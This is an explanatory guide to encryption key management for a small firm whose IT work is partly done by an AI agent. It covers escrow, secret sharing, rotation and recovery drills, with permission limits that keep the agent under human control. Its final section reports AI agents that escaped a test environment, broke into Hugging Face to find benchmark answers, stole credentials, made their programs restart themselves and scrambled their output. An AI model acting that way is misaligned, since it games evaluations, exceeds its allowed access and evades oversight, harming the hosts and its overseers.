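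AWS has since made blocking SSE-C the default. Its *Amazon S3 starts rolling out new security best practice* (2026) announced in April that new buckets, the containers in which S3 stores files, would block SSE-C. The *Default SSE-C setting for new buckets FAQ* confirms that the change is complete in 37 regions, with the exception of Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. AWS also blocked SSE-C on existing buckets, but only in accounts that had no files encrypted with it. An account with even one such file kept its old settings on every existing bucket.

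Anyone with permission to change a bucket's encryption settings can turn SSE-C back on, so the booking company should deny its agent that permission and check its older buckets by hand.

| Case | What decryption requires | Who had it afterwards | Could payment work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | A random disk key | Nobody | No |
| Codefinger, 2025 | The key sent to AWS | Attacker | Yes |
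| Sicarii, 2026 | A private key made on the victim's computer | Nobody | No |
| VECT 2.0, 2026 | The key and the nonces | Nobody, for files over 131 KB | Only for small files |
| JADEPUFFER, July 2026 | The printed key | Nobody, unless a log or transcript kept it | No, unless the operator's transcript kept it |
| ENCFORGE, July 2026 | The operator's private key | Operator, if they kept it | Yes, by design |

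### A safe order for encrypting data

In well-made ransomware, the program on the victim's computer can encrypt data but not decrypt it. A company can limit its own agent in the same way, as long as people at the company can decrypt the data. The order of the steps also matters, because deletion is the only one that nobody can repeat or undo.

1. Create the key in a key-management service.
2. Confirm that a named person can decrypt with it.
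3. Encrypt a copy of the data and leave the original alone.
4. Decrypt the copy from a separate account and compare it with the original.
5. Delete the original.

JADEPUFFER's program generated its own key, encrypted a copy of the data, and immediately deleted the originals without anyone checking that the copy could be opened.

### Encrypting the booking company's invoices

The booking company has 48,000 old invoices in plain text on a file server in its office. The director worries that a burglar could take the server, and the IT manager asks the agent to encrypt the invoices and move them to AWS.

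The manager creates a new master key in AWS's key-management service. The agent may request data keys for encryption but may not ask the service to decrypt them later. To stop the agent from keeping unencrypted data keys, the encryption script erases each one after use, and the manager reads the script before running it. Because the master key stays in the service, it can't be lost if the agent loses its memory.

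The director then opens a second AWS account that the agent has no login for, and the manager adds that account to the key's policy. The manager encrypts a short test message with the new key, and the director decrypts it from the second account. This takes a few minutes and catches a policy that appears to give people access but doesn't.

Before encryption starts, an ordinary script calculates a checksum for every invoice. A checksum is a short string that changes if the file changes. The manager stores the list where the agent can't edit it, and gives the agent read-only access to the file server. The agent encrypts each invoice and writes the result to a new bucket, with the wrapped data key beside it.

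The director now runs a second script from the separate account. It decrypts all 48,000 copies and compares their checksums with the list. The manager disables the agent's AWS identity during the test, so a pass shows that decryption doesn't depend on the agent. Because the script runs from another account, it also can't pass by using a data key or settings file left on the agent's machine.

Suppose 47,988 invoices match and 12 do not, all of them large scans whose uploads stopped halfway. The originals are still on the file server, so the agent encrypts those 12 again and the director repeats the test. If the agent had deleted each original after encrypting it, the company would have lost 12 invoices and might not have noticed until a tax inspection.

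A larger archive may take too long to decrypt in full. If a fraction f of the files is bad, the probability that a random sample of n files will include none of them is about (1 − f)ⁿ. With 1% of files bad and a sample of 300, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A sample that size would probably have missed the 12 bad scans, which were 0.025% of the invoices. VECT's flaw affected only files above a certain size, so the test should include the largest files as well as a random sample.

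Once every checksum matches, the manager waits 30 days and then deletes the originals, which the agent never gets permission to do. The file server's old backups also contain readable invoices, so the manager checks that the company doesn't need the backups for anything else and then sets a date for deleting them.

Each step has warning signs that the manager can look for without understanding the encryption itself.

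| Step | Warning signs |
|---|---|
| Create the key | The agent's script makes its own master key or password, a key appears in printed output, no new key appears in AWS's list, or storage logs show a customer-provided key |
| Confirm recovery | The policy names only the agent, AWS refuses the director's test, or the agent offers AWS's acceptance of the policy as proof |
| Encrypt a copy | Readable files disappear as encrypted ones appear, the originals' dates change, or total storage stays level when it should grow |
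| Test decryption | The agent runs the test itself, tests only small files, or checks that files open without comparing their contents |
| Delete the original | One script both encrypts and deletes, the deletion includes backups, old versions or logs, or the agent asks to delete early to free space |

The main drawback of this order is that readable invoices stay on the file server for another month. They have been there for years, so a month adds little risk. If the company had to give up the server tomorrow, it could skip the wait, but it should still run the decryption test.

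A live database is harder to encrypt because records change while the agent copies them. The company has to either stop new bookings briefly before the final copy, or keep a list of changes and apply them to the encrypted version. The director then tests that final version, because testing an earlier copy would leave the newest bookings unchecked.

### Alarms and permissions

Trend Micro recommends an alarm triggered when database tables are encrypted in bulk and then deleted. This would catch an agent's mistake as well as an attack. But JADEPUFFER's program encrypted and deleted the tables in one run, so an alarm that depends on the deletion may go off after the data is gone.

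In 1996, Young and Yung advised controlling and auditing access to encryption tools. That is harder to do with an agent that writes software, because it can write its own encryption code or use functions already built into a database. Permission to delete and overwrite is easier to control. The booking company's agent can read the original invoices but not change them, so if it loses the key to its encrypted copies, the company has wasted some storage but can encrypt the originals again.

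## Keeping a recovery copy through escrow and split keys

Once the booking company deletes its original invoices, it can read the encrypted copies only while someone can use the master key. The second AWS account protects against a mistake in the first account's permissions, but if someone deletes the key, both accounts lose the data. When a key can leave the service that uses it, an operator can keep a copy, or the means to rebuild it, with someone other than the key's everyday user. This is called key escrow.

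### Which keys need a copy

An operator needs a recovery copy of a key if losing the key would mean losing something that nobody can recreate. These are mostly keys that decrypt stored data. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1998), in *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption*, saw no business use for copies of any other kind of key. If two computers lose the key that protects their connection, they detect the loss at once and negotiate a new one.

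Login and signing keys should not have recovery copies, because the owner can replace a lost key. A copy would let its holder impersonate the owner and would weaken the owner's signatures as evidence, because someone else could have made them. If one key both signs and decrypts, the operator should replace it with two separate keys and copy only the decryption key.

Abelson and colleagues wrote that recovering a lost signing key is "simply never required". There are now at least two exceptions. A cryptocurrency wallet's private key signs payments, and nobody can issue a replacement, so losing the key means losing the money. The signing key at the top of the internet's domain name system can be replaced, but that takes years. It is therefore safer to base the decision to keep a recovery copy on whether someone could replace the key before its loss did serious harm than on the type of key.

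| Booking company's key | What happens if it is lost | Recovery copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Database password | The IT manager sets a new one | No |
| Payment API key | The finance lead requests another | No |
| Website's private key | The IT manager makes a new key and gets a certificate for it | No |
| Database and invoice master keys | The data becomes unreadable | AWS doesn't allow one, so the company needs another copy of the data |
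| Backup key | The backups become unreadable | Yes |

The inventory lists a copy of the website's private key in a server backup. The company doesn't need that copy, and a thief could use it to run a convincing fake of the booking site. The manager should exclude the key from future backups and replace it when the certificate expires in a few weeks.

The last row of the table is new. To avoid depending on AWS, the company now sends a nightly backup of its database and invoices to a second hosting company. A script encrypts each backup so that only one private key can decrypt it. The server has only the public key, so neither the server nor the agent can read old backups. The company will need the private key only in an emergency and has to decide who should keep it until then.

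### The Clipper chip

The US government proposed escrow on a far larger scale in April 1993. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that AT&T had announced a device for encrypting telephone calls in 1992. The government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, and persuaded AT&T to switch to a new government-designed chip called Clipper. Exporting strong encryption normally required an arms licence, but manufacturers could export products with Clipper freely.

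Each chip had its own permanent key, the unit key, and the government kept a copy split into two shares, each held by a different escrow agency. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit "access field" containing its serial number, a checksum, and the key for that call, encrypted with the unit key.

1. Investigators record the call and its access field.
2. They decrypt the field with a key common to all the chips and read the serial number.
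3. They give the number to the two agencies, and each returns its share of the unit key.
4. They combine the shares, recover the unit key, use it to decrypt the key for that call, and then decrypt the call.

The shares combined by exclusive-or, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. If one share is random, neither agency alone can learn anything about the unit key. But if either agency loses its share, the other can't recover the key.

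To stop people from using the chip without escrow, a Clipper device would not decrypt a call until it received a valid access field. The receiving chip didn't have the other chip's unit key, so it could check only the field's 16-bit checksum. In 1994 Blaze, who worked at AT&T's Bell Labs, found that someone could try access fields until one passed, which took about 65,536 (2¹⁶) attempts. The call would then go through normally, but the field would be useless to investigators.

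This flaw meant that the escrowed key might not help when the government needed it, though it did not expose anyone's calls. An operator takes the same risk if it lets an agent deposit a recovery key and checks only that the file exists and has the right length. The file could contain the wrong key, and the operator can find out only by decrypting something with it.

NIST (1994) replied that the design had met its basic objective of giving users very secure communications while preserving lawful wiretaps. It also stressed that the private sector could choose whether to use the technology. Voluntary use answers the worry about compulsion, but it makes the scheme less useful for catching criminals, who could choose other encryption.

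### The dispute over government access

The case for government access rests on warrants. A judge can authorise the police to search a house or tap a telephone, but strong encryption can make that authority useless. *Keys Under Doormats*, a 2015 paper by Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, quotes two leading advocates of access. David Cameron, then Britain's prime minister, asked whether the country should allow communications that the state could not read even with a warrant signed personally by the home secretary. James Comey, then director of the FBI, said investigators wanted a "front door" governed by court orders, and that designing access in from the start made more sense than patching it in later.

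Abelson, Anderson and nine other security specialists had first replied to such proposals in May 1997 with *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. In the 1998 edition, they attributed most of the danger to the government's requirements. Investigators wanted access to nearly all encrypted data, without the user's knowledge and within two hours, day or night. More than 17,000 US law enforcement agencies might send requests. For each request, an escrow agent would have to check the officer's identity, the court order and the target before releasing anything, and would have little time to investigate anything suspicious.

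An escrow agent's collection of keys would also attract thieves, and its own employees could abuse it. Splitting the keys would help, but the group estimates that splitting a key in half at least doubles the agent's costs.

By 2015 the group thought the potential damage had grown. Many services now delete each encryption key immediately after use, so a thief who breaks in later can't read earlier messages. Government access would require companies to reverse this practice. It would also make a huge number of programs more complex, and each addition could introduce a flaw. Engineers normally protect very valuable keys by keeping them offline or splitting them among several holders, but escrow agents could not practically do either because investigators wanted data quickly. The group also asked which governments would get access, since a messaging app used in China might have to give the Chinese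 police access as well.

The critics had the stronger technical case, although they did not try to measure how much escrow would help the police and so did not show that its drawbacks always outweigh its benefits. They pointed out that most escrow proposals up to 1998 had turned out to have weaknesses after they were first implemented, and that by 2015 law enforcement still hadn't stated its requirements fully enough for anyone to analyse. In 1992, an FBI unit wrongly predicted that within three years investigators would be able to understand at most 40% of wiretaps. The US government gave up its push for escrow in 2000, under pressure from industry and the European Union.

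### A company's escrow of its own keys

Abelson and colleagues did not object to a company keeping copies of its own keys. They suggested storing the copies in a bank safe deposit box, which would be far too slow for a government that wanted access within two hours. The booking company can wait a day for its backup key. It can also let everyone involved know when someone uses the copy, and it has only one key to back up.

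Whoever holds the recovery copy can still read every backup, and so can anyone who steals or extorts it from them. The copy has to stay safe for as long as the company keeps the backups. When the company has to erase old customer records, it must also erase the backups that contain them, because anyone with the copy could still read those records.

In 1998 the group could reasonably expect a supervisor to recognise an employee who asked for a key, even over the telephone. An AI agent can now write a convincing email in the director's name, and software can imitate the director's voice. Whoever holds the company's recovery material should therefore hand it over only in person.

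### How Shamir's secret sharing works

The Clipper agencies' method needed both shares to recover a key. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that lets an operator make more shares than recovery requires. It works because two points determine a line, while infinitely many lines pass through a single point.

Suppose the secret is 42 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The person splitting it chooses a random slope, here 17, which gives the line

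f(x) = 42 + 17x (mod 97).

"Mod 97" means taking the remainder after division by 97, so numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The three shares are points on the line.

- f(1) = 42 + 17 = 59
- f(2) = 42 + 34 = 76
- f(3) = 42 + 51 = 93

A fourth share would be 42 + 68 = 110, which wraps around to 13.

If the first and third holders combine their shares, they know that the line rises from 59 to 93 over two steps. The slope is therefore (93 − 59) / 2 = 17, and going back one step from 59 gives the secret, 59 − 17 = 42. Any other pair of holders gets the same answer.

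One share reveals nothing about the secret. The first holder knows that the secret plus the slope equals 59, mod 97. If the secret were 10, the slope would be 49. If the secret were 60, the slope would be 96, because 60 + 96 = 156, which wraps around to 59. Every possible secret from 0 to 96 fits exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely, so the share doesn't help the holder guess the secret. Without the wrapping, a holder who knew that the slope was positive could rule out every secret above 59.

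A real 256-bit key needs a much larger prime than 97, but the arithmetic is the same. To require three shares, the person adds a second random number and uses a curve, f(x) = s + ax + bx², where s is the secret and a and b are the random numbers. In general, k-of-n sharing uses a polynomial of degree k − 1 and gives out n points on it. Vault uses this scheme for its unseal key.

The basic scheme doesn't detect mistakes. If the first holder types 60 instead of 59 and the second types 76 correctly, the calculation gives a slope of 16 and a secret of 44. The holders discover the problem only when the key fails to decrypt anything.

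The scheme also doesn't protect the key while it is whole. Whoever splits the key has access to all of it, and so does the computer that reassembles it. As with Vault's unseal key, people rather than the agent should therefore create and split the backup key. The director and the IT manager do it on an offline computer that the agent has never managed.

### How many shares to make

Assume that over some period each share has a 5% chance of loss and a 2% chance of theft, and that what happens to one share doesn't affect the others. These percentages are only illustrations. With 2-of-3 sharing, recovery fails if the holders lose at least two shares. The probability is

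3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.73%.

The first term covers the three ways to lose exactly two shares, and the second covers losing all three. The same calculation with 2% gives the chance that thieves get enough shares to rebuild the key.

| Arrangement | Recovery fails | Thieves get the key |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 5% | 2% |
| Three whole copies | 0.01% | 5.9% |
| 3-of-3 shares | 14% | 0.0008% |
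| 2-of-3 shares | 0.73% | 0.12% |
| 3-of-5 shares | 0.12% | 0.008% |

Keeping extra whole copies of a key reduces the risk of loss but increases the risk of theft. Splitting the key and requiring every share to recover it has the opposite effect. Requiring only two of three shares, or three of five, reduces both risks compared with keeping a single copy.

The International Association for Cryptologic Research required key shares from all three trustees to decrypt the result of its 2025 election, so that no two of them could collude to read individual votes. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* reports that one trustee, Moti Yung, lost his share and the association had to nullify the election. Turner, in the news site DIGIT, reports that the association then adopted a 2-of-3 threshold and clearer written procedures for trustees. Two trustees could now collude,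 but on the table's assumptions the chance of losing the result falls from 14% to under 1%.

For the booking company, 2-of-3 is probably enough. A 3-of-5 split would reduce both risks further, but a firm of 40 might struggle to find five suitable holders and gather three of them quickly.

### When shares fail together

The percentages in the table depend on the shares being independent. If the company stores all three in the same password manager, they can all be lost or stolen with that one account. The risks then go back to 5% and 2%, the same as for an unsplit key.

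One AI agent may have access to shares that look separate. Suppose the director and the finance lead each save their share in their work email, and the agent can read both mailboxes to help with scheduling. An attacker who takes over the agent can get both shares and rebuild the key. If the chance of that is 2%, the key is about 17 times more likely to be compromised than the table shows. If the agent can also delete email, a clean-up task could destroy both shares.

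Even a small shared risk can outweigh the benefit of more holders. Let c be the chance of one event that destroys every share, such as a fire in the office where all the holders keep them. If r is the risk from independent losses, the total chance of failure is

c + (1 − c) × r.

With c = 1%, the chance of losing the key is 1.7% for 2-of-3 and 1.1% for 3-of-5. With 2-of-3, at most one share should be kept in the office, because a fire that destroyed two would make the key unrecoverable.

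The director keeps one share in a bank safe deposit box, the finance lead keeps one in a safe at home, and the company's outside lawyer holds the third. All three are on paper in sealed, numbered envelopes, and nobody photographs or scans them. The IT manager gets none, because the manager can already reach the encrypted backups.

### The root-key ceremonies

The domain name system translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the system, explains in *Inside the Room* that the root key-signing key signs a second key, which signs the data at the top of the system. Computers can follow this chain of signatures to confirm that nobody has altered an address. ICANN typically uses the root key four times a year, at formal ceremonies attended by staff and outside security experts.

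The key-signing key (KSK) for the DNS root zone takes years to replace. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends) describes a key change that had been under way for about a year and a half and was due to finish in October 2026. A backup is therefore worth the risk, even though anyone who stole it could sign false data.

*Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), from IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root, sets different requirements for using the root key and for rebuilding it. To use the key, at least three of seven "crypto officers" must insert their smartcards into the hardware module that contains it. Rebuilding it after the modules fail requires five of seven other credentials, each a share of a storage key. The storage key decrypts a backup of the root key that stays in the secure sites, so a thief would need both the shares and the backup.

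With the same 5% and 2% risks as before, 5-of-7 sharing fails through loss in 0.38% of cases, which is worse than 3-of-5. But thieves would collect five shares in only about one in 15 million cases. This suits the policy, under which undetected theft of the root key is completely unacceptable. Losing shares is less serious while the hardware modules still work, because the officials can make replacement shares.

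The holders must come from separate organisations and have no ties to ICANN or to Verisign, the company that maintains the root data. Each year they must prove that they still have their shares. Staff who carry temporary shares between sites must divide them so that no single courier can rebuild the key. A new root key can't go into service until its backups have reached every site. If anyone loses track of a backup on the way, the operator must treat that key as compromised.

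Every smartcard has the same PIN, 11223344, which is published in the policy, so nobody can lock the system by forgetting it. Security depends on the cards, the safes and the people in the room rather than on a secret PIN.

Anyone can check what happened in that room. For the ceremony on 12 August 2026, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) provides the planned script, a copy annotated during the event, footage from three cameras, and logs from the signing computer and the hardware module. It also provides the signing computer's operating system, with a checksum so that others can confirm they have the same copy. At the ceremony, the participants signed the key for the last quarter of the year and destroyed two old modules.

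IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) also covers missing officers, missing share holders, unavailable sites and lost backups. If the officers can't reach a site in time, staff may drill open the safe deposit boxes that contain the cards, while filming themselves. Staff can therefore bypass the three-officer rule, but doing so leaves a damaged box and a recording.

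A small company can skip secure sites and a live broadcast but still write a script before creating a key, have a witness note every departure from it, use a clean offline computer, and wait to encrypt anything important until each holder has confirmed receiving their share. The agent can help draft the script, but it should not be running on any computer in the room.

### Prime Trust's lost wallet

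Prime Trust, a Nevada company, held cryptocurrency for other firms and their customers. In March 2018 it created a wallet known as "98f", after the end of its address. Anyone approving a payment from the wallet needed a physical signing device, according to the company's bankruptcy filing, quoted in 404 Media's *The Wallet Event*. The backup was a set of steel plates engraved with the wallet's recovery phrases, which are lists of words that can rebuild the key. Prime Trust then lost the plates and could not get into the wallet.

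According to the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *In re Prime Core Technologies Inc*, Prime Trust began moving its cryptocurrency to a new system in July 2019 and believed it had finished in early 2020. In January 2021 it mistakenly gave customers the old wallet's addresses, and some of them sent money there. It discovered the problem only in December 2021, when a customer asked to withdraw more ether, a cryptocurrency, than the new system contained.

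The wallet had accepted deposits all that time because sending money to an address doesn't require its private key. An encrypted backup can fail in the same way, because the nightly script never needs the private key. If an agent restored an old settings file containing a retired public key, the nightly logs would still look normal.

Prime Trust spent $76.4 million on ether to cover withdrawals. Nevada alleged that the company used customers' money to do so (Kharif, 2023, *Nevada seeks to impound assets of a crypto wallet firm*). Prime Trust went into receivership and filed for bankruptcy in August 2023, when it valued the wallet's contents at $38.9 million.

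404 Media calls the lost wallet the main cause of the bankruptcy. It was a serious cause, but the court also found that the company had mixed its customers' assets so thoroughly that nobody could trace them to their owners. The steel plates could survive a fire, but nobody could find them. The wallet's loss was still easy to prevent, because someone could have sent a few dollars to the wallet and tried to send them back before giving out the old addresses.

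### Missing keys and missing money at QuadrigaCX

In January 2019, the Canadian cryptocurrency exchange QuadrigaCX announced that its chief executive, Gerald Cotten, had died in India the month before. The company had told customers that their money was safe but locked away in wallets Cotten had set up. The bankruptcy trustee's report, in Ernst & Young's *Motion Record* (2019), confirms that only Cotten had the wallet passwords and that investigators found no record of them.

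WJCT's *Crypto Mystery* reports that the six wallets, which were supposed to contain most of $137 million, had been empty since April 2018, months before Cotten's reported death. Once investigators found this, the case no longer looked like a simple lockout.

*QuadrigaCX*, a review by Ontario Securities Commission staff, concludes that most of the customers' losses of at least C$169 million came from fraud. About C$115 million of the losses came from trades Cotten made on the exchange under false names, using balances he had invented. He lost another C$28 million of customers' assets trading on other exchanges. No tribunal has tested these findings, because Cotten was dead and the company bankrupt, but the staff worked from trading records and the public ledger of cryptocurrency payments.

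A missing key can therefore conceal that the property is missing too. The same could happen with an agent's backups, because encrypted data looks random without the key. If an agent reports that it has lost the key to last year's backups, the operator can't tell from the files whether they contain the company's records or meaningless data. Cryptocurrency is easier to check because anyone can look up a wallet's balance without its key. For a backup, the operator needs evidence from before the loss, such as a successful test restoration.

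There was also a real lockout at QuadrigaCX. According to Miller Thomson (2025), the law firm representing its customers, the company accidentally sent some cryptocurrency to the inaccessible wallets on 6 February 2019, the day after it obtained court protection from its creditors. The trustee never found the keys. In December 2022 someone moved the bitcoin out without the trustee's authorisation, so somebody evidently had the keys or another way to use them. After a lockout, an operator should therefore treat the key as possibly stolen and assume that someone else can still read the data.

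### A recovery drill at the booking company

The booking company holds its first drill a month after splitting the backup key. In the scenario, the company has lost both its AWS account and the agent. It has to restore its bookings using only the second hosting company's backups and the paper shares.

Five people attend the drill. The director and the lawyer bring their shares, and the finance lead stays away to test what happens when a holder is missing. The IT manager does the technical work, the company's outside accountant witnesses and records each step, and a booking clerk checks the results. As in the invoice test, the IT manager first disables the agent's identity.

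1. The accountant picks one of the last 30 nightly backups at random.
2. The IT manager downloads it and copies it to a clean computer with no network connection.
3. The director and the lawyer show that their envelopes are still sealed, then type in their shares.
4. The computer rebuilds the private key, decrypts the backup and loads the database.
5. The clerk compares 20 bookings with printed confirmations and opens 20 invoices, including the largest scans.
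6. The manager erases the computer's disk, and the holders seal their shares in new numbered envelopes.

The company decides what counts as a pass before the drill starts, because people who have spent a day on it will be tempted to call a narrow failure a success.

| What they check | Pass |
|---|---|
| Key | The two shares rebuild it, and nobody uses another copy |
| Independence | Nobody needs the agent, Vault or AWS |
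| Completeness | The numbers of bookings and invoices match the totals printed on the night of the backup |
| Accuracy | All 20 bookings match their confirmations, and all 20 invoices open and show the right details |
| Freshness | The newest booking is from the day of the backup |
| Time | Staff can search the bookings by the end of the working day |

The drill fails if any one of these fails. Suppose the shares work, but the manager finds that the password for the second hosting company is stored only in Vault. In a real emergency, Vault might be down along with everything else, leaving the company with a working key but no way to reach the backup. The director adds a printed copy of the password to the safe deposit box. Two weeks later, the company repeats the drill with the finance lead in place of the lawyer, so the two drills together test all three shares.

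The drill also checks the public key on the server. An agent that could edit the backup script could replace the public key, by mistake or because an attacker had misled it, and the company would be unable to read any later backup. A random choice from 30 backups could miss a change made last week. The manager therefore removes the agent's permission to edit the script and compares the public key's fingerprint with a printed copy every Monday.

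After that, one drill a year is enough, plus another whenever a holder changes. If the lawyer loses the third share, the other two holders can rebuild the secret and make a new set. In the small example, they would keep the secret 42 but choose a new slope, say 30, which gives shares of 72, 5 and 35. An old share doesn't work with a new one, so the lost envelope is harmless on its own. But two old shares would still reveal the key, so the director and the finance lead burn their old shares while the accountant watches.

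## Replacing keys and taking them back

New shares make a lost envelope harmless, but the backup key they protect stays the same. If someone may have seen the key itself, the company needs a new key. Rotation replaces a key on a schedule, while the old one still works. Revocation makes a key invalid early, usually because someone has stolen or misused it. Revoking a key can break any program that still depends on it.

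### Rotating a password

In its inventory, the booking company found copies of the database password in tool-server settings and in two of the agent's transcripts, so this password should be replaced first. The website, the database gateway and the nightly backup script all log in with it. If the IT manager simply changed it, all three would stop working until someone updated them. A planned rotation avoids this by letting the old and new passwords both work for a while.

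1. Create the new version. The manager makes a second database login with the same permissions and a new random password, and stores the password in Vault.
2. Leave the old login active, so that both work.
3. Move every user. The manager switches the backup script, then the gateway, then the website, and restarts each one so that it drops its old connection.
4. Test. Each program does its normal work with the new login, and the database's log shows no more connections under the old one.
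5. Retire the old login. The manager disables it, waits, and then deletes it.

The wait in step 5 should be long enough to cover even the least frequent use of the password. A script that prepares quarterly tax figures won't show up in a week's log. As long as the old login is disabled rather than deleted, the manager can restore it in a minute.

The copies in the transcripts keep working until step 5. If the rotation stops at step 4, the company has two working passwords, including the one it knows has leaked.

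### Why old encryption keys have to stay

Nobody needs an old password once every program has the new one, but an old encryption key is still needed to read the data encrypted with it. An agent that followed the password procedure for an encryption key would delete the old key at step 5 and make that data unreadable.

With envelope encryption, an operator can rotate keys at three levels. As before, K is the master key, D the data key, W the wrapped data key and C the encrypted data.

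- **Use a new master key for new data only.** The service keeps the old version for decrypting old data. AWS does this when it rotates a master key automatically.
- **Re-wrap the data keys.** The service computes W′ = Encrypt(K′, Decrypt(K, W)). The data itself doesn't change. The operator can delete K once it has re-wrapped every data key, including those in backups.
- **Re-encrypt the data.** The operator makes a new data key D′ and computes C′ = Encrypt(D′, Decrypt(D, C)), which means reading and rewriting everything.

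If a thief has copied D, the first two options don't help, because D still decrypts C. Only the third protects the stored data, and it can't protect encrypted files the thief has already copied. If an agent has misused its permission to decrypt, the manager has to remove that permission. Rotating the master key won't stop the agent, because AWS uses the right version of the key for anyone who has permission.

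The backup key needs an overlap too. If the company keeps each nightly backup for 30 days, the holders have to keep their shares of the old key for 30 days after the script starts using the new one.

### A password that only the agent knows

Suppose the manager asks the agent to rotate the database administrator's password. The agent generates a random password, sets it in the database and then tries to save it in Vault. The save fails because the agent doesn't have permission to write there. While the agent investigates, the session grows long, and the agent's software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary to make room. The summary records that the agent rotated the password but doesn't include the new value.

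The website keeps running until its next restart, perhaps weeks later, because a database normally checks a password only when a program connects. Someone who controls the database server can usually reset the password, with some downtime. If the agent had changed the password on an encrypted archive instead, no one could reset it. JADEPUFFER's program lost its victim's key in much the same way.

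Saving the password before using it prevents this.

1. Generate the new password and save it in the secrets manager, marked "pending", beside the current one.
2. Read it back.
3. Set it in the database.
4. Log in with the value from the secrets manager.
5. Mark the new version "current".

If the program crashes before step 3, the old password still works. If it crashes later, the new one is already in storage. Either way, a person who tries both stored passwords will get in. Ordinary software should carry out these steps, even if an agent starts the process, so that the password never enters the model's conversation.

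### Certificates that expire in weeks

The CA/Browser Forum, a group of browser makers and certification authorities, requires public websites to replace their certificates more and more often. One reason is that browsers don't reliably check whether a certificate has been revoked, so someone who steals a website's private key can often use it until the certificate expires.

| Certificates issued from | Longest lifetime | Yearly renewals for 1,000 certificates |
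|---|---|---|
| Before March 2026 | 398 days | About 917 |
| March 2026 | 200 days | 1,825 |
| March 2027 | 100 days | 3,650 |
| March 2029 | 47 days | About 7,770 |

The last column is 1,000 × 365 divided by the lifetime in days, which assumes that every certificate runs to its final day. Careful operators renew earlier, and renewing 47-day certificates after 31 days means about 11,800 renewals a year. At 15 minutes each, 917 renewals take one person about six weeks, while 7,770 take a full working year.

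### Fixed programs or agents

Certificate renewal follows the same steps every time. A program asks the certification authority for a certificate, puts a file with agreed contents on the website to prove that it controls the address, collects the certificate and installs it. A fixed program does this well, and the task doesn't require a language model's judgement. An agent that got 99.9% of renewals right would still fail about eight times in 7,770, and each failure might be different. The agent might also try to fix a failed renewal by changing something else.

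A single bug in a fixed program can break every renewal. Spreading renewals over different days gives staff time to notice the problem before many certificates expire.

An agent is more useful for the irregular work around a rotation. It can search code for programs that use a password, write a renewal script for an old device, or work out why a renewal failed. At the booking company, the agent writes the renewal program and the IT manager reviews it. When a renewal fails, the agent may read the error log and run the program again, but it may not change keys or passwords itself. A separate daily check of the live website alerts the manager when the certificate has less than 14 days left.

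The program must also make a new private key at each renewal. Some renewal software can reuse the old one, which would leave the company relying on the key that the inventory found in a server backup. After the first renewal, the manager asks the certification authority to revoke the old certificate.

### The Hugging Face breach

Planned rotation depends on the operator having time. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the benchmark's answers. OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describe the incident in detail.

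On 10 July, an agent found access tokens belonging to 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with other agents. The next morning, an agent uploaded a dataset file that made one of Hugging Face's servers return its settings, including secrets. Later that day, agents ran commands on the servers and began reading the stores where the company kept its keys. Tailscale, which makes software for private company networks, reports that one of these stores held 136 keys.

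| Credential | What the agents did with it | How to end the access |
|---|---|---|
| 14 users' access tokens | Used the platform as those users | Revoke each token |
| Service tokens valid for 24 hours | Took full control of a server | Remove the accounts behind them, or wait for expiry |
| Shared connector credential | Gained administrator access to clusters of servers | Replace it and reduce its permissions |
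| Token-signing key | Forged tokens and downloaded a 731 MB private file | Replace the key wherever services check signatures |
| Tailscale key | Added outside machines to the company's network | Revoke the key and remove the machines |
| Code-repository key | Downloaded private source code and opened a draft change | Replace the key and revoke tokens made with it |

trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) gives the 24-hour lifetime of the service tokens. The agents also took database passwords, cloud keys, tokens for the company's internal messaging and dozens of API keys for outside services.

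In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes Hugging Face's dates for the whole campaign, which lasted about four and a half days, from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. By OpenAI's timeline, the first secrets left Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July, so the agents spent about 58 hours inside.

#### What Hugging Face revoked and rebuilt

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its first statement, reports that the company revoked and replaced the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised servers and began replacing other secrets as a precaution. It also advised users to replace their access tokens. Stopping the agents' programs would not have been enough because, as trackr.live explains, the agents had set them up to restart themselves on eleven servers.

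Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. The agents had left pieces of benchmark code on many machines, and staff struggled to tell this code from real malware, so they rebuilt any system they were unsure about.

It was also hard to work out which keys the agents had taken, because they had compressed and scrambled much of their output. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The investigators found the rest by reproducing the scrambling method. If Hugging Face had revoked only the keys from the first search, three quarters of the stolen secrets would have kept working. This is good evidence for replacing secrets widely at the start, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem*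 (2026) also lists mass replacement among the measures that worked.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the attack code. It then used an open model on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials from reaching another company.

#### Where the accounts conflict

OpenAI and Hugging Face agree on most of the sequence but differ on how much access some of the credentials gave. OpenAI reports administrator-level access to one cluster, which it calls read-only, and a program in another cluster with full control of its machine. According to Hugging Face's timeline, as trackr.live relates it, the agents gained full administrator rights on two clusters within one second. An investigator should plan for the wider access, because a key's permissions matter more than the recorded commands.

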